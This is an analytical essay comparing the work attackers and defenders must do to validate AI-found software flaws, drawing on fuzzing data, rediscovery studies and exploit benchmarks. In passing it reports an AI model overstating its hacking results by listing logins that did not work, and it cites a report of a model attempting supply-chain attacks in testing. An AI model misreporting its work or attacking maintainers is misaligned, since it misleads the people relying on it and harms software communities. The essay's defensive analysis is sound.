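# Unequal validation burdens of cyber attackers and defenders

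## From a suspected flaw to an attack or a fix

In computer security, attackers and defenders often start from the same suspected flaw in a piece of software, but they have to do different amounts of work before the suspicion is useful to them. An attacker wants a flaw that gives access to somebody else's system or data. A defender, such as a company's security team or the volunteers who maintain a free software library, wants to remove the flaw. Finding flaws used to require scarce expertise, which limited both sides. Automated tools reduced that need, and since 2025 AI models have reduced it much further. These models now report suspected flaws faster than people can check them. According to a well-known argument, this favors attackers, because they can discard every suspicion that leads nowhere, while defenders have to investigate all of them.

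An invented example shows what work attackers and defenders each have to do. Suppose a photo-sharing website uses a free library, written in the programming language C, to read photo files. Each file contains a caption, preceded by a number that gives the caption's length. The website loads the file into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The library's parser (the code that splits the file into its parts) then copies the number of bytes given as the caption's length, without checking that the file contains that many. If a 100-byte file gives its caption length as 5,000, the parser reads past the end of the buffer and copies whatever is next in memory, possibly part of another user's data. The site then displays the result as the caption.

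Programmers call this common mistake an out-of-bounds read. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. In the three components that parse disk images, out-of-bounds reads made up 54% of what the agents found. Languages such as Rust prevent the mistake, as CyberScoop noted in May 2026, but a lot of C and C++ code is still in use.

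### Where candidate findings come from

Fuzzing and AI code review could both find this flaw. Fuzzing means running a program on masses of generated inputs to make it crash. A fuzzer would take some ordinary photos, alter bytes in them, repeatedly feed the results to the parser, and keep the alterations that reach new parts of the code. Eventually one of them changes the length field. Reading slightly past a buffer often causes no visible error, so testers usually add a sanitizer, a layer of checks that halts the program at the first illegal memory access. In AI code review, a language model reads the source code and reasons about what could go wrong. In April 2026, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, advised maintainers to have the model rank the source files by how likely they are to contain a security flaw and then examine them one at a time.

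A candidate finding is a suspected flaw that a tool or model has reported and nobody has yet confirmed. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, counting every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before any sorting. The dashboard is the AI company's public tally of flaws its models have found in open-source software. A vulnerability is a confirmed flaw that lets someone break a security rule of the software, such as the rule that one user cannot read another's data. Validation is the step between the two. For a defender, it means establishing that a candidate is real and what it would let an attacker do.

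A crash alone does not establish a vulnerability, partly because many crashes can have the same cause. *GPTrace* (Herter, 2025) describes this as a routine nuisance of fuzzing, and it happens with AI agents too. GPT-6 Sol, the most productive model that Kim and colleagues tested, crashed Windows 431 times while finding 116 distinct bugs. Even a distinct bug may break no security rule. For example, a malformed photo may only close the viewer of the person who opened it, who loses a few seconds. By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities, and it lists 50,000 bugs alongside them.

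A fuzzer reports a suspected flaw along with an input that triggers it. *Code-Augur* (2026) points out that code review does not supply such an input, so somebody still has to build one, and it has to enter the program where a real attacker could. The model may have read the photo parser correctly but missed an earlier function that rejects any file whose caption length exceeds the file's size. Its report would then be wrong, even though it was well argued.

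In *OpenAnt* (2026), a language model flagged 376 findings across a set of projects, and a further pass that simulated an attacker left 190. Running those confirmed 144, and most of the rest were inconclusive or did not reproduce. Common reasons for rejecting a finding were that the code cleaned the input first, that a login blocked the attack, and that the only victim would be the attacker.

### The defender's route

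Suppose the candidate is real and its finder reports it to the library's maintainers. A useful report explains the cause and includes a proof of concept, which is an input or program that demonstrates the flaw, usually without being a usable attack. In this example, it is the 100-byte photo. CNCF warns reporters that maintainers will treat anything without a proof of concept as low priority. It also describes proofs of concept that prove nothing. A few do not compile, and others attack an imitation of the application that the model wrote, which often suggests that the real one is not vulnerable. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says that the code-hosting company GitHub now requires people to validate AI-assisted findings before submitting them.

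The maintainers then try to reproduce the problem. Kim and colleagues automated this step for the 334 reports in their main comparison of models, rebuilding each proof of concept and running it on four fresh virtual machines. They rejected 58 reports, mostly because the proof did not build or never produced a crash. Of the 248 findings that counted, 62 had a proof that crashed Windows in only some of the four runs, so a maintainer who runs a proof once and sees no crash cannot conclude that the report is false.

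The next step is to check whether the report is a duplicate, meaning that another report already covers the same flaw. Kim and colleagues count two reports as duplicates if one minimal fix would stop both. If the website's search index and its thumbnail generator both call the caption parser, the one missing check can lead to two reports with quite different crash records. Bai, She and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of how Linux kernel bugs get from discovery to repair, that wrongly merging two reports hides a real bug, while failing to merge duplicates wastes time.

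Some duplicates come from rediscovery, when two parties independently find the same flaw. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer reports receiving 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and usually three to five duplicates. Handling a rediscovery by a friendly finder takes the maintainer about an hour. Rediscovery by an attacker is worse because the attacker doesn't report the flaw. When Anthropic still had more than 21,000 candidate flaws waiting to be checked, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws and wondered how many of them attackers would exploit first.

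Somebody also has to rate the flaw's severity. For the photo library, this depends on what is usually stored next to the buffer and on who can supply a photo. A website that takes uploads from anyone is in more danger than a desktop program that opens its owner's own pictures. A bug's visible symptom can be misleading about its severity. Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 fixed bugs that syzbot, Google's automated fuzzer for Linux, had reported. About a quarter first looked harmless, appearing as a warning or a hang, for example. In roughly a tenth of those cases, the eventual fix changed code that bears on memory safety.

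Triage means confirming findings, merging duplicates, rating severity and assigning the work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) expresses the hours this takes in a cost formula that includes validation time for every candidate, whether or not it proves real.

Remediation covers everything from writing a fix to installing it on the affected systems. The patch for the photo parser might be a single line that compares the stated length with the bytes remaining, but working out where that line belongs can be the slow part. In the Linux data, bugs that had to be fixed somewhere other than where the crash occurred took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 days for the rest. The maintainers also have to test that the patch stops the proof of concept and that ordinary photos still open. Some faulty patches pass such tests, and at least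 4.1% of the Linux fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection.

The maintainers then release a new version, often with a CVE (an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities) so that users can tell whether the flaw affects them. Anthropic explains in an update on its bug-finding program that finders conventionally keep a flaw private for 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives users time to install the fix.

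The maintainers can't install the fix for everyone who uses the library. The photo site has to update its copy, and every phone app and mail program that includes the library has to be updated too. Old versions still in use need their own patches. One three-line Linux fix, for example, went into seven old versions.

The backlog consists of findings that defenders know about but have not resolved, and it can build up at any of these steps. CNCF wrote that the influx had already blocked some projects completely at triage, and that Kubernetes was starting to get stuck on writing and releasing fixes as well. CNCF expected the blockage to keep moving to later steps.

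### The attacker's route

An attacker can start with the same candidate, produced by the same kind of tool, but must then build a working exploit and use it. An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a result the attacker wants. The 100-byte photo is not an exploit, because it returns whatever is next in memory, which will mostly be useless. The attacker needs something valuable, such as the key to an administrator's account, and must get it from the live photo site, with its particular version, settings and defenses.

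Attackers validate an exploit by checking that it works on the target. Pesoli and colleagues stress that a crashing input may give the attacker no useful foothold, a foothold may not lead to a reliable exploit, and an exploit that is reliable on a test machine may fail against a hardened target.

Attackers can skip several of the defender's tasks, though. They don't need to work out whether two crashes share a cause, or rank findings they don't intend to use. They also don't need to check whether ordinary photos still open afterwards.

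The vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a fix is publicly available. After the patch comes out, it is an n-day, which is publicly known but still exploitable on every system that has not updated. Attackers do not have to search for an n-day, because comparing the old parser with the new one reveals the line that the maintainers added. Releasing the patch therefore also helps them attack users who are slow to install it. AI can help with the comparison. In November 2026, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to analyze security patches and generate exploits.

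In *Core Collapse*, an essay for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, Mogull (2026) imagines an attacker and a defender discovering the same flaw in common software at the same moment. The attacker rapidly develops an exploit with AI and hands it to an agent to run. The defender uses AI to write a patch, then has to test it and deploy it everywhere without taking down live systems, or perhaps wait for a vendor to distribute it. Mogull assumes the exploit is quick to develop and does not measure this, so the example illustrates the defender's extra steps better than it establishes the attacker's speed.

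### The argument in four premises

The case for an attacker's advantage can now be put in plain form:

1. One working exploit is enough for an attacker.
2. Attackers can cheaply discard what does not work.
3. Defenders must confirm and rank every report.
4. Defenders must fix everything.

Automating discovery without automating validation shifts the offense-defense balance toward offense. This balance compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. More candidate flaws give an attacker more chances to find the one exploit they need, but they give a defender more work, even when most turn out not to be real.

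Ulrich Lang (2026) gave a recent version of the argument in August on the website of ObjectSecurity, a vendor that stands to gain from it because its product checks such findings. Lang wrote that an attacker can "explore a thousand hypotheses, discard the ones that fail ...", while defenders must eventually evaluate every credible finding and then prioritize it, mitigate it or consciously accept it. This version is more careful than the bare premises, because defenders can accept some flaws instead of fixing them all, and Lang grants that false leads use up an attacker's compute and time and carry some risk of detection.

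Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, but for a different reason: AI produces thousands of findings while remediation gets no faster. A defender who could validate every suspected flaw instantly and for free would still have that problem, so the conclusion might hold even if validation were not the reason.

The premises can also fail separately. If most confirmed flaws were safe to leave alone, premise 4 would be false, but premise 3 would still hold. If failed attempts took a lot of resources or exposed the attacker, premise 2 would be much weaker. The following sections examine the premises in order, then whether the conclusion follows from them.

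## Why one missed flaw can be enough

Premise 1, that one working exploit is enough for an attacker, is much older than AI bug-finding. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates it with a hypothetical example in which two people test Windows 2000 for bugs. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and an information-sharing deal with allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

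Anderson supposes that the product has 1,000,000 bugs and that each takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. Testing therefore finds one bug every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Anderson's assumed rate gives figures ten times smaller. Brian's 10,000,000 hours of testing would find 10,000 bugs. His chance of having found Paddy's would be 1%, because those hours are a hundredth of the average time needed to find a particular bug.

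The slip makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. He writes that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. At the stated rates, Brian has slightly less than a 10% chance of finding it in ten years. Paddy can use any of a million bugs, but Brian has to find the one Paddy has, which takes about a million times as much testing, and Brian can do only 10,000 times as much as Paddy.

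Anderson considered three ways out of this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers or, more realistically, a gray market where he can swap finds with other subversive groups, but he would still need far less testing than Brian. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might if half of the critical ones were of the same kind. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write. He also expected Microsoft to start ignoring Brian's reports because there would be so many, an early version of the triage problem.

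### The general form

The argument also holds for figures other than Anderson's. Suppose the defender has fixed a fraction f of the flaws in a product, and an attacker holds j flaws drawn at random from the same large pool. The chance that the defender has fixed any one of the attacker's flaws is f, so the chance that the defender has fixed all of them is f^j. If f is 0.9, an attacker with one flaw fails 90% of the time, but an attacker with ten fails only about 35% of the time. To hold the attacker with ten flaws to a 10% chance of success, the defender would have to fix about 99% of all the flaws in the product. Against an attacker with 100 flaws, the defender would have to fix about 99.9%.

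A fix counts towards f only once it is running on the target, so flaws in the backlog and patches that the target hasn't installed don't count. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If a company patches late, an attacker may be able to use a flaw that defenders have already found.

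AI lets both sides test more, and in Anderson's example the effect depends on the size of the increase. The table multiplies Paddy's and Brian's testing hours by the same factor and assumes that Brian fixes every flaw he finds.

| Testing by each side | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Bugs Brian finds in a year | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Anderson states it | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
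| 10 times as much | 10 | 95,000 | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 632,000 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | nearly all 1,000,000 | 0.05 |

A hundredfold increase for both is very good for Paddy, but a thousandfold increase leaves him with almost nothing. Murphy and Stone describe the same pattern, taken from a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe. Further investment by both sides helps the attacker while investment is low, but once it is high, it helps the defender, because an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws. They add that real systems rarely stay the same, and that new features, vendors' updates and even bug fixes introduce new flaws.

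The assumption that Brian fixes everything he finds also favors him. With a hundred times as much testing, he would have to confirm and repair 632,000 bugs in a year. If he confirmed and repaired only a tenth of them, Paddy would have about 94 usable bugs instead of 37. Finding more bugs helps Brian only to the extent that he can confirm and fix them.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Anderson's argument relies on different testers finding different bugs. The formula f^j relies on a stronger assumption, that the attacker's flaws are a random sample, which real ones are not. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and a popular fuzzer can reach 90 of them. The defender runs the fuzzer and fixes those 90, so f is 0.9. An attacker with the same fuzzer will never find anything new, but another who reads the code by hand finds the remaining ten, all of which work. For ten flaws, the formula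 gives a 35% chance that the defender has already fixed them all, but the true chance is 100% for the first attacker's flaws and zero for the second's.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how much the two sides overlap. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 zero-day exploits from a private group of exploit developers, dating from 2002 to 2016. They measured how often outsiders found and publicly disclosed the flaws behind these exploits. In the median year, outsiders disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that the group still had in stock, and in the median 90-day period, 0.87%. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%. An exploit's average life expectancy was 6.9 years, but a quarter of them lasted no more than about a year and a half.

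Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used developers' bug records instead. Of the 2,679 flaws they examined, mostly of high or critical severity, 12.7% had been reported by at least two parties. The rate was 21.9% for the Android operating system, 14.0% for the Firefox browser, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

The first version of that paper, published in July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. A blog post, *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), checked 468 of the supposed Chrome duplicates and found that in most cases Google's automated testing system had filed the same bug twice. It estimated that only about 45 were genuine. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the mistake, and the revised paper counts only duplicates reported by two different parties. It still counts a bug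 found by both Google's fuzzer and an outsider, which seems right here because attackers can run fuzzers too.

Even after the correction, the two studies' results differ widely. Herr and colleagues found three-month rediscovery rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with less than 1% in the RAND data. They attribute most of the gap to what each study compared. The RAND study took flaws that a skilled group had selected for use in attacks and compared them with flaws that later became public. The bug records cover any two people who reported the same flaw to a developer, whatever their skill. Search methods also matter because, as Ablon and Bogart point out, fuzzing often finds different flaws from manual analysis. Less severe flaws may also attract more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programs, reported a rediscovery rate of 16.9% for its most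 severe category and 28.1% for the next one down.

Both methods miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, a serious flaw that two parties discovered within days of each other in 2014. The RAND data cannot include rediscoveries that other private groups kept secret. Premise 1, though, depends on how many of an attacker's flaws defenders also know about, and the RAND figure comes closer to measuring that. In the RAND data, about one in seventeen of a skilled group's flaws became publicly known in a typical year.

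Both data sets end before AI models were finding large numbers of flaws, and AI could raise the rates. Ablon and Bogart note that researchers could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones, if they all use the same techniques. Herr and colleagues write that attackers are more likely to be using a tool if it is widely available. Both conditions would hold if attackers and defenders ran the same few models on the same code.

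There is little evidence that this is already happening. The maintainer mentioned earlier receives mostly AI-written reports, and about one in eight is a duplicate, which is roughly what one would expect from the 2017 rates. VulnCheck predicted rediscoveries among Anthropic's unchecked flaws but did not give a count.

If AI tools converge on the same flaws, how fast defenders fix them will matter more. A company that scans its software before release with the model attackers will later use, and fixes what it finds, could remove most of the flaws they would find. If it leaves the results in a backlog, attackers will probably find the same flaws, and may do so quickly. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues recorded came within a month of the first report.

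### Whether one fix makes a difference

Anderson's result depends on the number of flaws, so it matters whether real software has few or many. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, raised this question in his essay *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014). If vulnerabilities are sparse, every fix improves security, because even an adversary who already knew about the flaw can no longer use it. If vulnerabilities are plentiful, the ones the US government finds will mostly differ from the ones China finds, and patching them won't make it much harder for criminals to find another.

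The security expert Dan Geer, quoted in OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government*, argued that removing one flaw out of six closes about a sixth of the ways in, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but still wanted the government to disclose and fix almost all of those it found. He reasoned that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so when one person finds a flaw, somebody else probably soon will or recently has. He cited Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years before its two finders came across it. He also valued tools that find and fix whole classes of flaws. Geer's arithmetic doesn't apply to these because they don't remove flaws one at a time.

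In principle, testers can estimate how many flaws they have missed. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook, describes planting 100 deliberate errors in a program. If a tester finds 70 of them, along with 70 genuine errors, about 30 genuine ones probably remain. The overlap between two testers' findings can also provide an estimate. If a defender finds 50 flaws and an attacker finds 40, with ten in common, the defender has found a quarter of the attacker's flaws. This suggests that the defender has found a quarter of all the flaws and that there are about 200 in total.

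By this reasoning, the low overlap in the RAND data would mean that flaws are very plentiful. But the estimate works only if all flaws are equally easy to find. Ablon and Bogart therefore allow that flaws may be plentiful, very hard to find, or both. If a few flaws are so obscure that hardly anyone finds them, fixing one could be worth a lot even though the overlap is low. The estimate can also err in the other direction. According to the textbook chapter, the bugs that testers have not found usually differ from those they have, so reality is almost always worse than the estimate.

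Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a third answer to Schneier's question. Intensive research can find and fix the flaws in a particular project, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, because they are sparse there. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes fast. This answer is probably the most useful for premise 1, because it makes the value of a fix depend on the attacker's options. An attacker who has to get through one well-studied program has few flaws to exploit, so each fix makes the attack noticeably harder. But if the attacker can use any program the target runs, including obscure plug-ins and old internal tools, flaws are plentiful and a single fix changes little.

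### When an attack needs several flaws

In practice, a successful attack often takes more than one flaw, although everything above assumed that one was enough. Suppose a flaw in the photo library from the earlier example lets an attacker run code on the website's server. The site runs the library in a sandbox, which keeps that code away from the rest of the machine, so the attacker needs a second flaw to escape. The customer records are on another server, and getting into it takes a third. Ablon and Bogart mention that exploit developers may need a separate flaw just to learn where things are in memory before they can continue. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that Schneier attributes to the United States and Israel, used four zero-days.

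The attacker also has to avoid being noticed along the way. Some defenders call this the intruder's dilemma, because the intruder has to get every step right while the defender needs to block or notice only one. If attacks work this way, premise 1 is backwards.

Suppose the site has three independent layers, and its defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in each. By the earlier formula, an attacker who holds one flaw per layer has a 10% chance of getting past any given layer and a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. The two extra layers make the attack a hundred times less likely to succeed, even though the defenders haven't fixed a larger share of the flaws.

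This protection weakens as attackers collect more flaws. With ten flaws for each layer, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting past any given layer and a 28% chance of getting past all three. With fifty, the chance of getting past all three is about 98%. Layers therefore help most when attackers have few usable flaws, and a large supply would make them less effective unless defenders fixed a larger share.

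The calculation also changes if the layers share a weakness. They might all use the same library, or one administrator's password might open all of them. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the shared part, which opens every layer, and each layer tested separately still lets the attacker through 10% of the time. The attacker then gets through all three about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as when the layers were independent. Testing the layers one by one would not show this difference. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5%, whereas adding a fourth independent layer to three independent ones would cut it from 0.1% to 0.01%.

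Real programs can share a weakness. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of how shared code affects patching, describes a vulnerability in both Adobe Reader and Adobe Flash. At the time, Reader updated itself automatically by default but the Flash plug-in did not, so a computer could have the fix in one program and still have the flaw in the other.

Herr and Schneier point out that a skilled attacker can combine many less severe bugs into one serious exploit. A minor flaw that a defender sensibly ranked as unimportant may therefore be the one the attacker still needed to complete the exploit.

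The other half of the intruder's dilemma is detection. Suppose the defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each of the three steps and always react in time. The attacker then stays unnoticed through all three steps only 34% of the time, and the 28% chance of a break-in with ten flaws per layer falls to about 9%. Monitoring therefore adds a lot of protection, as long as somebody acts on the alarm before the attacker finishes. Staying hidden is much harder for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years than for an attacker copying a database, who has to stay hidden only until the copy is complete.

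An attacker who is caught could also lose the exploit, since defenders can study it and have the flaw fixed. Ablon and Bogart asked exploit developers about this, and none believed that a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it. They blamed routine changes to the code and, less often, other researchers. This is weak evidence, because the developers don't know what their customers do with the exploits, but it doesn't support the idea that using an exploit usually exposes it.

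The intruder's dilemma also assumes that the attacker has chosen a particular victim, but many criminals will accept any victim. If 1,000 websites each had an independent 0.1% chance of falling to an attack, an attacker able to try them all would have a 63% chance of breaking into at least one. If the sites all ran identical software with identical settings, their outcomes would tend to be the same, so the attacker would usually break into none of them but occasionally into all of them. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable companies have always far outnumbered the people trained to attack them, and that AI removes this limit by replacing some of the human labor.

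Premise 1 is therefore close to literally true when a single flaw gives attackers what they want, such as when a public website leaks an administrator's key. When an attack takes several steps, one missed flaw is enough only if the attacker can already complete the other steps, if the layers of defense fail together, or if there are enough other victims to try. One missed flaw is least likely to be enough against a specifically targeted organization with independent layers of defense and staff who are watching for intruders and can respond in time.

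## How attackers check that an exploit works

Premise 2, that attackers can discard what does not work with little effort or expense, is only partly true. Attackers need to establish less about a failed idea than defenders do. But an exploit that succeeds once on a test machine may be useless against a real target, and finding that out can take time and money and sometimes expose the attackers.

### Why a failed attempt can cost so little

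In the photo example, the exploit works if a malformed photo makes the site display the administrator's key and the key opens the account. The attacker needs no further evidence and doesn't have to convince anyone else. If the site displays something useless, the attacker can alter the photo or move on to another flaw without finding out what went wrong.

Attackers can use a quick test that misses many usable flaws, as long as it finds some, because an attacker who wrongly rejects a flaw loses one opportunity. Defenders have to look into failures more carefully. A proof of concept that fails once may still target a real flaw, and if a library's maintainer wrongly rejects that flaw, every user of the library stays exposed.

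Duplicates are also a minor problem for attackers. If two candidates turn out to be the same caption flaw, the attacker has wasted at most some computing time.

Attackers can also stop checking once they find an exploit that works. Suppose a tool reports 500 candidates, and an attacker could turn five of them into working exploits. An attacker who checks N candidates in random order, k of which would work, needs (N + 1)/(k + 1) checks on average to reach the first success. In this example that is about 84 checks, while a defender has to check all 500. Stopping early saves less when fewer candidates would work. If only one would, the attacker's average rises to about 250.

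But the two sides' checks are different tasks. The defender has to confirm that the code breaks a security rule, while the attacker has to build something that obtains the key. If building and trying an exploit took six times as much work as confirming a candidate, the attacker's 84 checks would take about as much work as the defender's 500. Failing with little consequence gives attackers an advantage only if each attempt also takes fairly little work.

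Testing an exploit gives a clear result, so an AI agent can write one, run it and revise it based on what happened, without a person judging each attempt. The software developer Simon Willison has quoted an argument that exploitation research is a nearly ideal problem for such agents, because models combine knowledge of a vast amount of code with pattern matching and brute force.

Some attackers already use AI to check exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published flaws and check proofs of concept that exploit them. Google's analysts thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

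Attackers can't rely on a model's report that an attack worked. In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign in which its model Claude did most of the hacking. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a summary by the AI security testing company Irregular, people set the objectives and rough limits, and the system did the scanning, break-ins and data collection in thousands of small steps. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results, listing login details that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results themselves. Testing a login takes seconds, but deciding whether a stolen document is really secret may require someone who knows the subject.

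Published exploits can be just as misleading. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes Google on the many "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't." Google was describing a problem for defenders, but attackers who collect exploits from the internet have to sort through the same ones.

### What attackers still have to test

An attacker who wants to use an exploit on somebody else's system needs to know how often it works. The photo exploit depends on what happens to be next to the buffer, so it might return the key for only one upload in fifty.

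Showing that an exploit is reliable takes many more runs than showing that a flaw exists. One illegal memory access is enough to show a maintainer that a parser reads past the end of its buffer. To be 95% confident that an exploit works at least 90% of the time, an attacker needs 29 successful runs in a row, because a less reliable exploit would have a less than 5% chance of producing that streak. For 99% reliability at the same confidence level, the attacker needs 299 successful runs in a row.

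These runs may take little effort. If the attacker has a copy of the software, a script can do them overnight. More effort is needed when the exploit fails too often and the attacker has no better flaw to use, because a person or a model then has to find out what went wrong. According to premise 2, attackers can skip this work.

The exploit also has to fit the target. Many exploits for memory flaws depend on where a program keeps its data, which can differ between versions. The site may also have protections that the attacker's test machine lacks, such as the sandbox mentioned earlier. Attackers can install free or commercial software and practice on it, but they usually can't install a private company's own web service, so they may have to run their first realistic test on the live system. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with AI agents in deliberately vulnerable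 test environments, and took this as a sign that the attackers wanted to make exploits more reliable before using them.

#### What brokers pay for

Prices in the exploit trade give some idea of how much these properties are worth. Exploit brokers buy zero-day exploits, which interest customers such as governments. Pesoli and colleagues cite the prices that one of them, Crowdfense, reportedly offered in 2024:

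| Target | Price offered |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android | up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari | up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome | up to $3 million |

Buyers pay the most for exploits that work remotely and reliably on the versions they need, without any action by the victim and with little risk of detection. An input that only crashes a phone would not sell for that much. The seller has to have tested the exploit for all of these properties.

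The prices do not measure the cost of testing. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a price also depends on how scarce and exclusive the exploit is, what legal risks it carries, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to get the same result, perhaps with a stolen password. Still, prices multiplied as the large vendors hardened their products, and people in the trade attributed the rise to the extra complexity and time that exploitation required.

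Crowdfense's offers date from before AI models could write sophisticated exploits. An oversupply can push prices down, so a large fall in prices since 2024 would be good evidence that AI had made reliable exploits easier to produce. Stable prices would be harder to interpret, because stronger defenses or greater demand could keep prices up even if AI had made the work easier.

#### The risk of being noticed

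A failed attempt on a live target can give the attacker away. For example, a malformed photo might crash a website's parser, and the crash would appear in a log. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of working, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The probability that an attacker who keeps trying gets in before being noticed is p/(p + (1 − p)d).

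| Chance that an attempt works | Gets in if 1% of failures raise an alarm | Gets in if 10% do | Gets in if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 27% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 77% |

An attacker whose attempts rarely work depends almost entirely on the defenders not paying attention. Rehearsing on a private copy helps because nobody is watching for failures there, and the attacker can leave the real target alone until the exploit works, say, half the time. In the table, defenders are assumed to act on every alarm they notice. Many organizations don't, so their effective d is lower.

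Attackers who will accept any victim can tolerate more failures, since being shut out of one site leaves the others.

Attackers' current AI tools are fairly conspicuous. Markovic reports that several groups have carried out real intrusions with open-source frameworks built for authorized security testing. These frameworks can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics in response to the target. But Google found that they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the underlying models improve.

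#### A criminal zero-day that may have failed

Attackers who find a real flaw can still get its details wrong. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminal groups had planned a mass attack together, using a zero-day in a popular open-source system administration tool. The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check that many sites require after a password. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, partly because their script contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had made up.

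The exploit required a valid username and password, so the criminals would have had to obtain login details for each victim. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. In a mass attack, the same error could recur at every victim, and defenders would learn from the failures what to look for.

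The effect of the errors is hard to judge because Google found the exploit and informed the vendor, which may have prevented the attack. The criminals might also have corrected the mistakes after a few failures. The case suggests that AI-written exploits can reach the planning stage without adequate testing, but it is weaker evidence that testing is difficult.

### How far AI has lowered the cost

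Early in 2026, Anthropic measured how much harder it was for a model to exploit a flaw than to find one. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits, and counted an exploit as successful only if it read and wrote a file on the target computer, which made success hard to dispute. Claude succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits were crude, and they worked only because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, including its sandbox.

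The two successes therefore cost about $2,000 each. If there were 400 attempts, each cost about $10 and one in 200 worked. Individual failures were as cheap as assumed in premise 2, but the two successes would have been of little use to an attacker, because defeating the protections of an ordinary copy of Firefox would have taken more flaws and more testing.

Models improved quickly after that. When Anthropic repeated the experiment in April 2026, again without the browser's sandbox, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits 181 times. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing. GPT-6 Astra also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. One browser attack took 29 hours, on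 a build that lacked some of the released version's protections.

The perfect score probably overstates what the model can do with unfamiliar flaws. The software company Anaconda describes an internal version of the test that used only vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded on about 39% of them with a limit of about 75,000 output tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce). The older GPT-5.6 Sol needed nearly twice that limit to reach 11%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, or Astra may have learned about some of the older ones in training. A higher token limit might also have raised its score.

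Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar progress on real software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a specific security goal and grades the challenges by difficulty.

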